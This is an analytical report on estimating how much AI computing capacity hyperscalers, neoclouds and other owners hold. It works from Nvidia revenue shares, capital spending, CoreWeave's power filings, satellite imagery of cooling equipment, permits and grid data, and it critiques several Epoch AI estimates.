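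The May figures conflict with Epoch AI's reading of the older labels. In the quarters that ended in July 2024 and April 2025, the share for cloud providers was higher than the share for all of Hyperscale, even though Hyperscale should also include Meta. For the April 2025 quarter, adding Epoch AI's 13% estimate for Meta to the "just under 50%" for cloud providers gives about 62%, compared with 45% for Hyperscale in the May figures. Nvidia may have included some smaller clouds in its earlier remarks.

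The estimate for the full year was much closer to Nvidia's own figures. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the five companies had accounted for over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the past year. A month later, Nvidia published figures in which Hyperscale made up 54.5% of data-centre revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January.

The August revision raised that 54.5% to 63.9%, because the reclassified company had spent about $18 billion during the year. Nvidia said only that the company's business model had changed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the analyst Gene Munster connects the change with SpaceX, which absorbed xAI. *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division now earns money from hosting deals with companies such as Google. The reclassified company's purchases were about $0.3 billion in one quarter and $8.4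 billion in another, which would also fit a buyer with a few very large sites.

Munster estimated that SpaceX accounted for about 3% of Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter ending in April 2026, but the revision moved $5.2 billion in that quarter, or about 6%. Either his estimate is too low or the company isn't SpaceX. Oracle's estimated purchases are similar in size, but Oracle was already a public cloud, so it should have been in Hyperscale from the start.

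The reclassified company brought in at least 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between February 2022 and October 2025. If that company is SpaceX, Epoch AI has probably underestimated how many chips it owns. Epoch AI attributes about 550,000 H100e to SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, which it says is around 3% of the Nvidia capacity sold since 2022. It bases this estimate on when SpaceXAI's data centres began operating, and warns that the method usually counts chips late.

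In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Hyperscale revenue was 56% of Nvidia's data-centre total, and other customers spent $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia's CFO, Kress, expects those other customers to bring in roughly half of the data-centre business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Customer shares from 2024 or 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to who is buying now.

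### Dividing the share among five companies

Analysts have estimated how much each hyperscaler buys, but Epoch AI found little public work more recent than early 2025. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. Omdia had estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

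The two sets of estimates imply similar proportions, but Omdia's counts may be too low. Omdia's total for Nvidia is well below Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covered only part of the year. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia's figure for Meta, though it never confirmed that it did. Epoch AI therefore uses Omdia's numbers only for the proportions between companies.

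Bloomberg's percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes sales of gaming chips that hyperscalers presumably don't buy. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI divides the percentages by 0.88 and rounds. It then adjusts the 2025 shares to fit Nvidia's remarks and the companies' capital spending.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
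|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers get discounts. If they make up a fraction $h$ of the market and pay a fraction $d$ less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

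SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get discounts of around 5–10% compared with neoclouds. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by a factor that is between 1.03 and 1.06 when $h$ is one half.

The 2025 column has the least direct evidence, but it matters most because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024.

### Checking against capital spending

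Hyperscalers publish their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, but not how much of it goes on AI chips. Even so, an analyst's estimate is probably wrong if it implies that a company spent an implausible fraction of its capex on Nvidia hardware.

This works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $194 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. A 21% share would mean that Microsoft spent about $41 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 37% of its roughly $110 billion in capital spending. An 11% share would mean that Meta spent about $21 billion, or 30% of its $72 billion in capital spending.

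Epoch AI thought 11% was too low for Meta's share of Nvidia's sales, because the portion of Meta's capex spent on Nvidia products would then have shrunk in 2025, while Meta's overall capex was growing rapidly, presumably because of AI. At 13%, the portion would have grown slightly. But Epoch AI also built a simple model that estimated Nvidia purchases from capex, and it gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Comparing these shares with capex can therefore rule out large errors (a 25% share would have taken two-thirds of Meta's capex) but can't distinguish between 11% and 13%.

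The check is weaker for Google because it also builds data centres for its TPUs. Google's capex in 2025 was about $18 billion higher than Meta's. But Google spent $12–13 billion on TPU chips alone, and Epoch AI believes Google's total spending on TPU data centres was probably several times that, well above the $18 billion gap. This is consistent with Google buying less from Nvidia than Meta did, but it leaves a wide range of possible shares. Amazon's capex, the largest of any hyperscaler, is even harder to interpret because a large minority of it goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure, and Amazon also builds data centres for Trainium.

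For these two companies, reports of individual orders are more useful. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Each order was therefore worth at least about 5% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue, before counting any other chips. Some customers later cancelled or delayed orders because the racks overheated. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for either Amazon or Google. It also considers 15% unlikely, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

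A more recent announcement suggests that Amazon will keep using Nvidia's chips. Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million GPUs over two years, starting in the quarter that ended in October 2026. A million a year would be about a sixth of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Amazon's share will probably be smaller, since Nvidia expects to keep growing.

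Oracle's capex is easy to interpret, but its accelerator purchases are hard to estimate because analysts have studied the company much less. Epoch AI found only one estimate of these purchases, Omdia's for 2024. Oracle's capex rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025, so that estimate is a poor guide to its later purchases.

Epoch AI first compares Oracle's capex with Meta's and Microsoft's, which would imply that Oracle accounts for about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. It raises this estimate to 7–8% because Oracle leases its data centres and says that the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment. At 7.5%, Oracle would have spent about $14.5 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 41% of its capex. That is a larger share than at Microsoft or Meta, as expected for a company that spends little on buildings.

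Epoch AI also compared this share with Oracle's largest project, the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. The share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwells by September, or 250,000 H100e, so it would have received about half of Oracle's purchases. That is plausible, but the comparison is not a precise test because nobody outside Oracle knows what fraction went elsewhere. Press reports are also inconclusive. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene, but at less than $50,000 per GPU those chips should cost about $20 billion.

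### How much does each company own?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the other four. If the world total was 20 million H100e, 71% of that is 14.2 million, and subtracting Google's chips leaves 9.2 million. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips account for about 0.9 million of this. Dividing the rest according to the 2025 shares of Nvidia's revenue gives the estimates below.

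| Owner | Capacity at the end of 2025 (H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | Rough division |
| Amazon | 2.4 million | Rough division plus Trainium2 |
| Meta | 2.1 million | Rough division |
| Oracle | 1.2 million | Rough division |
| CoreWeave | 0.8 million | Power capacity in its filings |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | Estimates of its sites |

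The rough division ignores AMD's chips. Counting them would shift some capacity towards Meta. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main accelerator in 2024, and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI has so little evidence for 2025 that its interval for Meta's share of AMD's chips runs from 30% to 60%. The division also leaves out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, as does Epoch AI's comparison of the largest owners.

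The ranking's reliability depends on which companies are compared. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia's total is between 12 and 18 million H100e, and that Microsoft's share of it is between 19% and 23% and Meta's between 11% and 15%. Microsoft could then have as little as 2.3 million H100e and Meta as much as 2.7 million, so their ranges overlap. But Microsoft's low figure requires a small Nvidia total and Meta's high figure requires a large one, and for any single total, Microsoft has at least a quarter more than Meta. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns readers who compare its intervals about this.

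This reasoning doesn't apply to every pair. Amazon owns many Trainium chips and Meta doesn't, so an error in Nvidia's total affects Meta's estimate more than Amazon's. Amazon's estimate is 2.4 million H100e and Meta's is 2.1 million before adding its AMD chips, so it's unclear which owned more. Errors in the shares can also make a ranking less certain, because when Nvidia's total for the hyperscalers is fixed, overestimating Amazon's share usually means underestimating someone else's. Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google the same 2025 share of Nvidia's sales because it can't tell which bought more.

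Google's lead is more secure. Even at the bottom of the TPU interval, it would have about 4.1 million H100e including its Nvidia chips, compared with 3.4 million for Microsoft. However, all of these estimates describe the end of 2025, and most of the chips now in existence may have been sold since then. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that the world's capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

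### CoreWeave: from megawatts to chips

CoreWeave is the best-documented neocloud because it has published both its GPU counts and the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025, after the company had stopped publishing GPU counts.

1. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. It had therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per GPU.
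2. Epoch AI assumes that virtually all of the added chips were H100s or H200s. Each of these draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the 1,472 watts goes to other server parts and networking.
3. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW by the end of the year, an increase of 490 MW.
4. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and installed them after a delay that shrank from about three months to five weeks.
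5. It estimates 2,080 watts for each B200 and 2,258 watts for each B300, again including other equipment. Dividing the added power among the chip types then gives about 247,000 new GPUs.

The result is a fleet of about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 758,000 to 805,000 H100e. The interval extends about 3% either side of the central estimate, which is narrow for a company that published no GPU count that year.

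The interval is narrow because the Monte Carlo simulation varied only three things: Nvidia's sales of each chip, the installation delay, and the power drawn by equipment around each Blackwell. It didn't vary the assumption that CoreWeave buys the same mix of chips as everyone else. At Epoch AI's power figures, a megawatt of Blackwells provides at least 1,100 H100e, while a megawatt of Hoppers provides about 680. If 98 MW of the 2025 expansion (a fifth of the total) went to Hoppers instead of the Blackwells Epoch AI assumed, the estimate would fall by more than 40,000 H100e, to below the bottom of the interval.

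The simulation also assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power, the power available to servers and network equipment, rather than the building's total power. This assumption has better support, because Epoch AI separately calculated from H100 server specifications that each GPU should need 1,454 watts of IT power, close to the 1,472 watts implied by CoreWeave's filing.

Epoch AI also checked its CoreWeave estimate against Abilene, where it estimates 510,000 H100e on 590 MW of IT power in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. Applying this ratio to CoreWeave's 850 MW gives 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI says this "aligns with" its estimate, and the two differ by only 6%, but 734,000 is outside the estimate's 90% interval.

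The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because Abilene was built around Blackwells, while CoreWeave's first 360 MW mostly powers Hoppers, which provide less computing capacity per megawatt. A fairer comparison would apply Abilene's ratio only to the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025. That gives about 423,000 H100e, and adding roughly 249,000 for the older chips brings the total to 672,000, 14% below Epoch AI's estimate. Abilene may have had power ready for chips that hadn't arrived, in which case its ratio is too low. But either the Abilene or the CoreWeave figures must be off by more than the CoreWeave interval allows.

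CoreWeave's revenue provides some support for the higher estimate. Epoch AI calculated that CoreWeave's estimated fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, assuming rents of $2 an hour for Hoppers and $3 for Blackwells, with 80% of the chips in use. CoreWeave actually earned $5.1 billion. But more than half of the year's new capacity arrived in the last quarter and had little time to earn anything, so the comparison mostly tests the estimate for older chips. The result also depends on the assumed rents.

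The estimate for CoreWeave also depends on when a chip counts as its own. When Epoch AI includes chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, its estimate is 852,000 H100e, with an interval from 811,000 to 866,000. This interval doesn't overlap with the one for installed chips. The documentation lists 79,000 GPUs as waiting to be installed, but its totals rise by only 23,000, so one of the numbers appears to be wrong.

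A Monte Carlo interval shows only how much the result varies when the chosen inputs vary. For CoreWeave, a range from about 670,000 to 850,000 H100e would cover both the Abilene comparison and the chips awaiting installation. That range is almost four times as wide as the published interval, even though CoreWeave is one of the companies with the best data.

### What company filings leave out

Most owners disclose less than CoreWeave. Private companies generally don't have to publish accounts, and CoreWeave's GPU counts became public only in March 2025, when it filed to list its shares. Epoch AI found no readily available figure for the chips owned by Crusoe, another large neocloud, even though Crusoe helped develop Abilene.

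Joint ventures make it unclear which company should be counted as the owner of the chips. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second large site in Memphis, and will own part of Hyperion, a data centre planned by Meta. Epoch AI attributes Colossus 2 entirely to SpaceXAI for simplicity. At Abilene, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the computing hardware. A list of building owners would omit Oracle, which reportedly buys all of that hardware.

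Leasing also makes it hard to tell who controls the chips. Kress said in August 2026 that hyperscalers were buying capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own data centres. Nvidia records those chips as sales to the neoclouds, so the hyperscalers' share of its revenue understates how much computing capacity they control. Nvidia also has its own cloud division, which reportedly rents its hardware from Oracle and neoclouds.

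Many chips reach their owners through server makers. Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them, but most of these customers are direct buyers, such as the companies that assemble the servers. Nvidia uses purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data to work out who eventually received the chips. The official share for hyperscalers is therefore partly an estimate, though Nvidia has much better information than outsiders.

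Even the simple rule of counting all TPUs as Google's no longer works. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPU v7 chips from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of 1 gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates this at about 600,000 chips, which it expected to be 10–20% of the year's TPU production, assuming that total shipments might pass 4 million. Its later estimates add up to only about 1.7 million for the first three quarters, including the roughly 800,000 that *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimated for the third. If Anthropic receives everything it ordered for 2026, its share could exceed 20%, and counting those chips as Google's would overstate Google's purchases.

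Epoch AI calculates "Other" by subtracting the named owners' chips from the total, so any mistake in the subtraction makes "Other" wrong too. In April 2026, it corrected one such mistake, a double count of Oracle's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Oracle's Nvidia chips hadn't been properly subtracted, which inflated "Other" by 1 million H100e.

The double count inflated "Other" by a much larger percentage than it inflated the world total. Epoch AI estimates that owners outside the main named companies hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia's capacity. If Nvidia chips make up about 14 million of the world's 20 million H100e, that quarter is 3.5 million, and an extra million would inflate it by nearly 30%. The double count also lowered the hyperscalers' estimated share, which Epoch AI put at about two-thirds in its newsletter and now puts at 71%. Adding a million nonexistent H100e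 to the world total would lower 71% to about 68%, so the double count could account for most of the difference.

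## What can satellite images and power data reveal about a site?

Estimates of chip sales and ownership don't show where the chips are. To work out what a particular site holds, researchers study satellite images of its buildings and records of its power supply. The chips are indoors, but their cooling equipment is usually outside. Analysts use this equipment to estimate how much electricity the site can use, and then how many chips that electricity could run.

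### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually first learns about a site from company announcements, news stories, commercial databases or social media, then looks for the exact buildings. For example, it read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Satellite images of the county showed a large area of freshly cleared land, and the buildings on it matched Amazon's campus in Indiana. Epoch AI also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre.

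Finding a site with no such lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centres can look too generic to identify unless analysts already know roughly where they are. Analysts look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size would have trucks and loading bays instead.

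AI data centres are easier to recognise than ordinary ones because they produce so much heat in so little space. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs uses over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a typical non-AI rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But the signs vary between countries. In China, substations are often indoors, and a substation next to a data centre may serve other customers.

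Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, can show when a company cleared land or put up a building. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and recent images that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The site's IT power is then

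$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n \times c}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of cooling units, $c$ is the capacity of each, and $k$ is a "cooling overhead". The overhead is needed because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

A facility's total power is its IT power multiplied by its peak PUE (power usage effectiveness, the ratio of total power to IT power, here at full load). Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 for all others. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total power, so $k$ should be between 1 and the peak PUE.

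The next step converts power to a number of chips:

$$N = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{w \times s \times o}$$

Here $w$ is the rated power of one chip. The server overhead $s$ covers the other parts of the server, such as CPUs and memory, and the IT overhead $o$ covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. For Nvidia's GB200 system, Epoch AI uses 1.53 for $s$ and 1.14 for $o$. With a PUE of 1.4, the three overheads multiply to 2.44, so the GPUs use about 41% of the site's peak power. Multiplying $N$ by the H100e of each chip gives the site's computing capacity.

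### Google's buildings in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its cooling model with a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model puts their total capacity at 210.5 MW. Epoch AI compares this with a permit document that gives a maximum water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute corresponds to one "ton" of cooling-tower capacity, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

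$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 212 \text{ MW}$$

The permit's number covers two buildings, so the apparent near-perfect match is misleading. *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environmental regulator (NDEE), lists 14 towers with two cells each and a flow of 5,160 gallons a minute per cell. Seven towers would therefore handle half the total flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW.

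The 210.5 MW seems more likely to be the model's estimate for both buildings, mislabelled as one building's, than a twofold overestimate of this building's cooling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 MW of IT power, which would make 210 MW of cooling per building far too much. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, lists Building 1 at 87 MW. Building 1 also has 41 large generators, which together burn about 296 MW of fuel at full power. At 40% efficiency, they would supply about 119 MW of electricity, far too little for a building that produces 210 MW of heat. The model may well be accurate for Omaha, but the published comparison doesn't show that.

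### The type of chip matters more than the power

Two sites with the same IT power can have very different computing capacities. The table shows what 100 MW could run. It assumes 1,472 watts per H100, as implied by CoreWeave's filings, and uses Epoch AI's estimates for the other chips.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips at 100 MW | H100e at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,472 W | 68,000 | 68,000 |
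| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,090 W | 48,000 | 120,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,670 W | 60,000 | 140,000 |

The power per chip is uncertain. Epoch AI gives the IT overhead for Nvidia systems a 90% interval from 1.00 to 1.35. For an H100, whose share of server power is 1,275 watts, going from the low end to the high end reduces the number of chips at 100 MW from 78,000 to 58,000. For other companies' chips, Epoch AI mostly uses the overheads of Nvidia's GB200 system, so the TPU row assumes that Google's servers are about as efficient as Nvidia's.

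The type of chip at a site is usually a guess. Epoch AI assumes that a site holds the chips its owner was buying one quarter before it began operating. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, this means a mix of TPU v6e and v7. At Omaha, Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to each of the five existing and planned buildings. But it estimates that Building 1, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100e, Building 2 has 48,000, and Building 3, which opened around June 2026, has 111,000. It projects 304,000 for Building 4 and 401,000 for Building 5, both in 2028. The tenfold difference between Buildings 1 and 5 comes entirely from assumptions about chips. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with newer ones, the building might look no different from above.

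A wrong guess about a site's owner also leads to a wrong guess about its chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI decided the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would probably belong to Meta. It then replaced some of the Rubin chips in its projection with older B300s, and the total fell from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. A week later it cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although the estimated power had fallen by only 1%. Epoch AI had assumed the site mostly held Huawei's 910C, but the new estimate includes other Huawei chips and many H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

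Even when a company discloses its power capacity, the number of chips remains uncertain. OpenAI reported using about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch doesn't know exactly when OpenAI's suppliers switched to Blackwells, or whether the 1.9 GW is IT power.

### Which megawatts?

The megawatts in a company's announcement may cover only the servers, all IT equipment or the whole facility. By Epoch AI's figures, 110,000 GB200 GPUs need about 202 MW for the servers, 230 MW for all IT equipment and 322 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.4. Someone who mistook the 322 MW for IT power would estimate about 154,000 GPUs.

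This mistake seems to have affected Epoch AI's comparison of CoreWeave with Abilene, which assumed that Abilene had 510,000 H100e on 590 MW of IT power. But 590 MW is almost exactly the facility power of four Abilene buildings, which Epoch AI estimates at 147 MW each. Epoch AI's site data later gave nearly the same capacity, 509,000 H100e, on only 421 MW of IT power.

With the lower figure, Abilene has about 1,210 H100e per megawatt instead of 864. Applying the new ratio to the power CoreWeave added in 2025, and adding its older chips, gives a fleet of about 841,000 H100e, which is 8% above Epoch AI's estimate. The old ratio gave a fleet 14% below that estimate. The correction removes the main reason to think CoreWeave had far fewer chips than Epoch AI estimated.

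### How accurate are estimates for single sites?

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It could check the cooling capacity directly in two cases and calls its estimates for them "near-perfect", though one of the two appears to be Omaha. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

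These results partly reflect fitting, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data. The maximum error was larger before the adjustment. Epoch AI concludes more broadly that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

If a site's power is estimated at 100 MW, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4, the range is 71 to 140 MW. If the site has B200s, its capacity is 85,000–167,000 H100e. If it could have either H100s or B200s, the range widens to 49,000–167,000 H100e. Estimates for most large sites are less uncertain than this, because the owner and opening date usually rule out some types of chip.

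Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the range of estimates. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each building, including direct reports of capacity and calculations from cooling equipment and chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 provides a better test because a company document later gave the number of chips. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there and estimated that they could cool roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX's later stock-market filing described a first cluster of "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" and 210 MW, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The match was a little lucky, because SemiAnalysis seems to have left no allowance for power used outside the servers. With Epoch AI's overheads, 200 MW of IT power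 would have been enough for 96,000 GPUs, which would still have been only 13% too low. By June 2026 the site had grown a lot, and its visible cooling suggested about 850 MW of IT power, 10% less than Epoch AI calculated from the filing.

Images of cooling equipment can also expose exaggerated claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI could see only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The difference is too large to be explained by any plausible error in the model.

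The biggest errors come from misidentifying what is in the image. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat for their size. Its model estimated 1.5 GW, and Epoch AI noticed the mistake because that much power was unrealistic for the size of the building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts Building 1 at 369 MW. A similar mistake that made a power estimate only 50% too high would be much easier to miss.

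The corrected figure may still be wrong. *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), from SynMax, a company that sells data on construction projects, lists the two halls of the first Fairwater facility at 72 MW and 42 MW. The total, 114 MW, is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate, and the difference between IT and facility power is too small to explain the gap. Unless the two figures cover different equipment, at least one is badly wrong. At Epoch AI's ratio of computing capacity to power, its own estimate implies about 446,000 H100e and SynMax's implies about 138,000.

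The cooling model can't produce an estimate for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips use more power.

Images also don't show which buildings are for AI. Epoch AI had included five older buildings in its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site because it believed Meta had refitted them with 129,000 H100s. An industry expert familiar with the project said those chips were elsewhere and that one of the site's tent-like buildings wasn't for AI. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore cut its estimate of the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

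### Permits

Permits can fill some of these gaps, particularly in the United States. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre with backup generators normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their power. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power. This method works even for Amazon buildings with no visible cooling. The plans for one of Amazon's sites for Anthropic include 238 emergency generators. However, the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than they need to run at full capacity.

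A permit also shows what a company may build, which can be much more than it has built. Nebraska's 2023 construction permit for the Omaha site allowed 176 main generators, but the operating permit the state drafted in 2025 covered only 81. Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a public notice from July 2026, proposed allowing 76 more generators and 24 more cooling towers. At seven towers per building, there would be enough towers for three more buildings. This is good evidence that Google plans to expand, but in May the land for Buildings 4 and 5 was still empty. A permit like this can be hard to find because the applicant is Westwood Solutions LLC, not Google.

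Developers also often scale back their plans. Crusoe reduced its Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Some companies build more than their permits allow. The Federation of American Scientists reported that aerial photographs of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although the company had permission for only 15.

Outside the United States, permits are often not online, so analysts depend more on company statements. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structure of its data centre in Ajman was complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from that month showed unfinished foundations and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

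### Are the chips running?

A finished building may not have any working chips in it, but Epoch AI usually infers the opening date from the building's appearance. For example, it counted Omaha's Building 1 as operational from April 2024 because the roof had been finished for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five.

At Abilene, this kind of inference overestimated how much capacity was running. Epoch AI had estimated that 600 MW would be running by 1 April 2026, but a post by Oracle three weeks after that date implied that only 200 MW was. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's computing capacity later doubled within a week, and half of the increase was a correction. On 28 October, it revised the estimate from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e, and on 1 November it added another 255,000 for newly finished buildings.

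Forecasts have tended to be early too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Epoch AI later estimated that Colossus 2 passed 1 GW between April and June, and Abilene around the start of November. It estimated that Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power in late November, so Prometheus probably still hadn't passed 1 GW of facility power.

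Thermal cameras can provide more direct evidence, because working chips give off heat. When SynMax flew a drone over Fairwater in August 2026, parts of one hall's cooling array were warm and others cooler, which suggests that the hall was running below full load. The neighbouring hall showed no strong heat signal, but its cooling units are on the sides of the building, so it may still have been running. At a site in Vineland, SynMax (2026) found that the cooling equipment on a 50 MW unit was cold more than seven months after the unit's reported opening date. These are SynMax's interpretations of its own images, and it sells the service.

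Satellites can also carry thermal cameras. SatVu, which operates such satellites, says one of its images shows which parts of a large US data centre are active and which are dormant. Its newest satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That should be enough to tell which building is warm, but not to count chips.

A low heat reading is also ambiguous, because chips can be installed but idle. Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average. If a 100 MW site uses 70 MW, it could be full of chips that are sometimes idle, or 70% full of chips that are always busy. Capacity is therefore the better guide to how many chips a finished site could hold, while heat or electricity use is better for checking whether it has opened.

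### Power data from utilities and grid operators

Electricity companies sometimes disclose how much power they supply to a site. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists could check the second number against a new substation at the site, which was about the same size as an existing one with a planned capacity of 150 MW.

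But 300 MW from the grid would be a poor estimate of the power the site can use. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, excluding cooling. A site with its own gas turbines can run more chips than its grid connection alone could power, and the turbines don't appear in the utility's figures.

Requests for future grid connections can overstate a site's near-term capacity. The grid operator MISO planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load around the Fairwater site in 2026. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to have 737 MW of IT power when the second opens in early 2027, or about 1,030 MW for the whole facility even at a PUE of 1.4. The request may include later buildings or other equipment. Like a permit, it is better evidence of what a company intends to build than of what it has installed.

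### Can national energy estimates check the chip counts?

If we knew how much electricity a country's AI chips used, we could divide it by the power per chip to check sales estimates independently. But most published energy figures are calculated from hardware counts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 for servers, cooling and other overheads. Working backwards from 30 GW would therefore return the sales figures that Epoch AI started with.

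The best-known official estimates have the same limitation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates US data-centre energy use for the government by calculating the number of servers in use from shipments and multiplying it by typical power use. Its 2016 report put consumption in 2014 at about 70 terawatt-hours (TWh), but its 2024 report lowered that to 58 TWh using better shipment data. The International Energy Agency's global estimates also rely heavily on server shipments.

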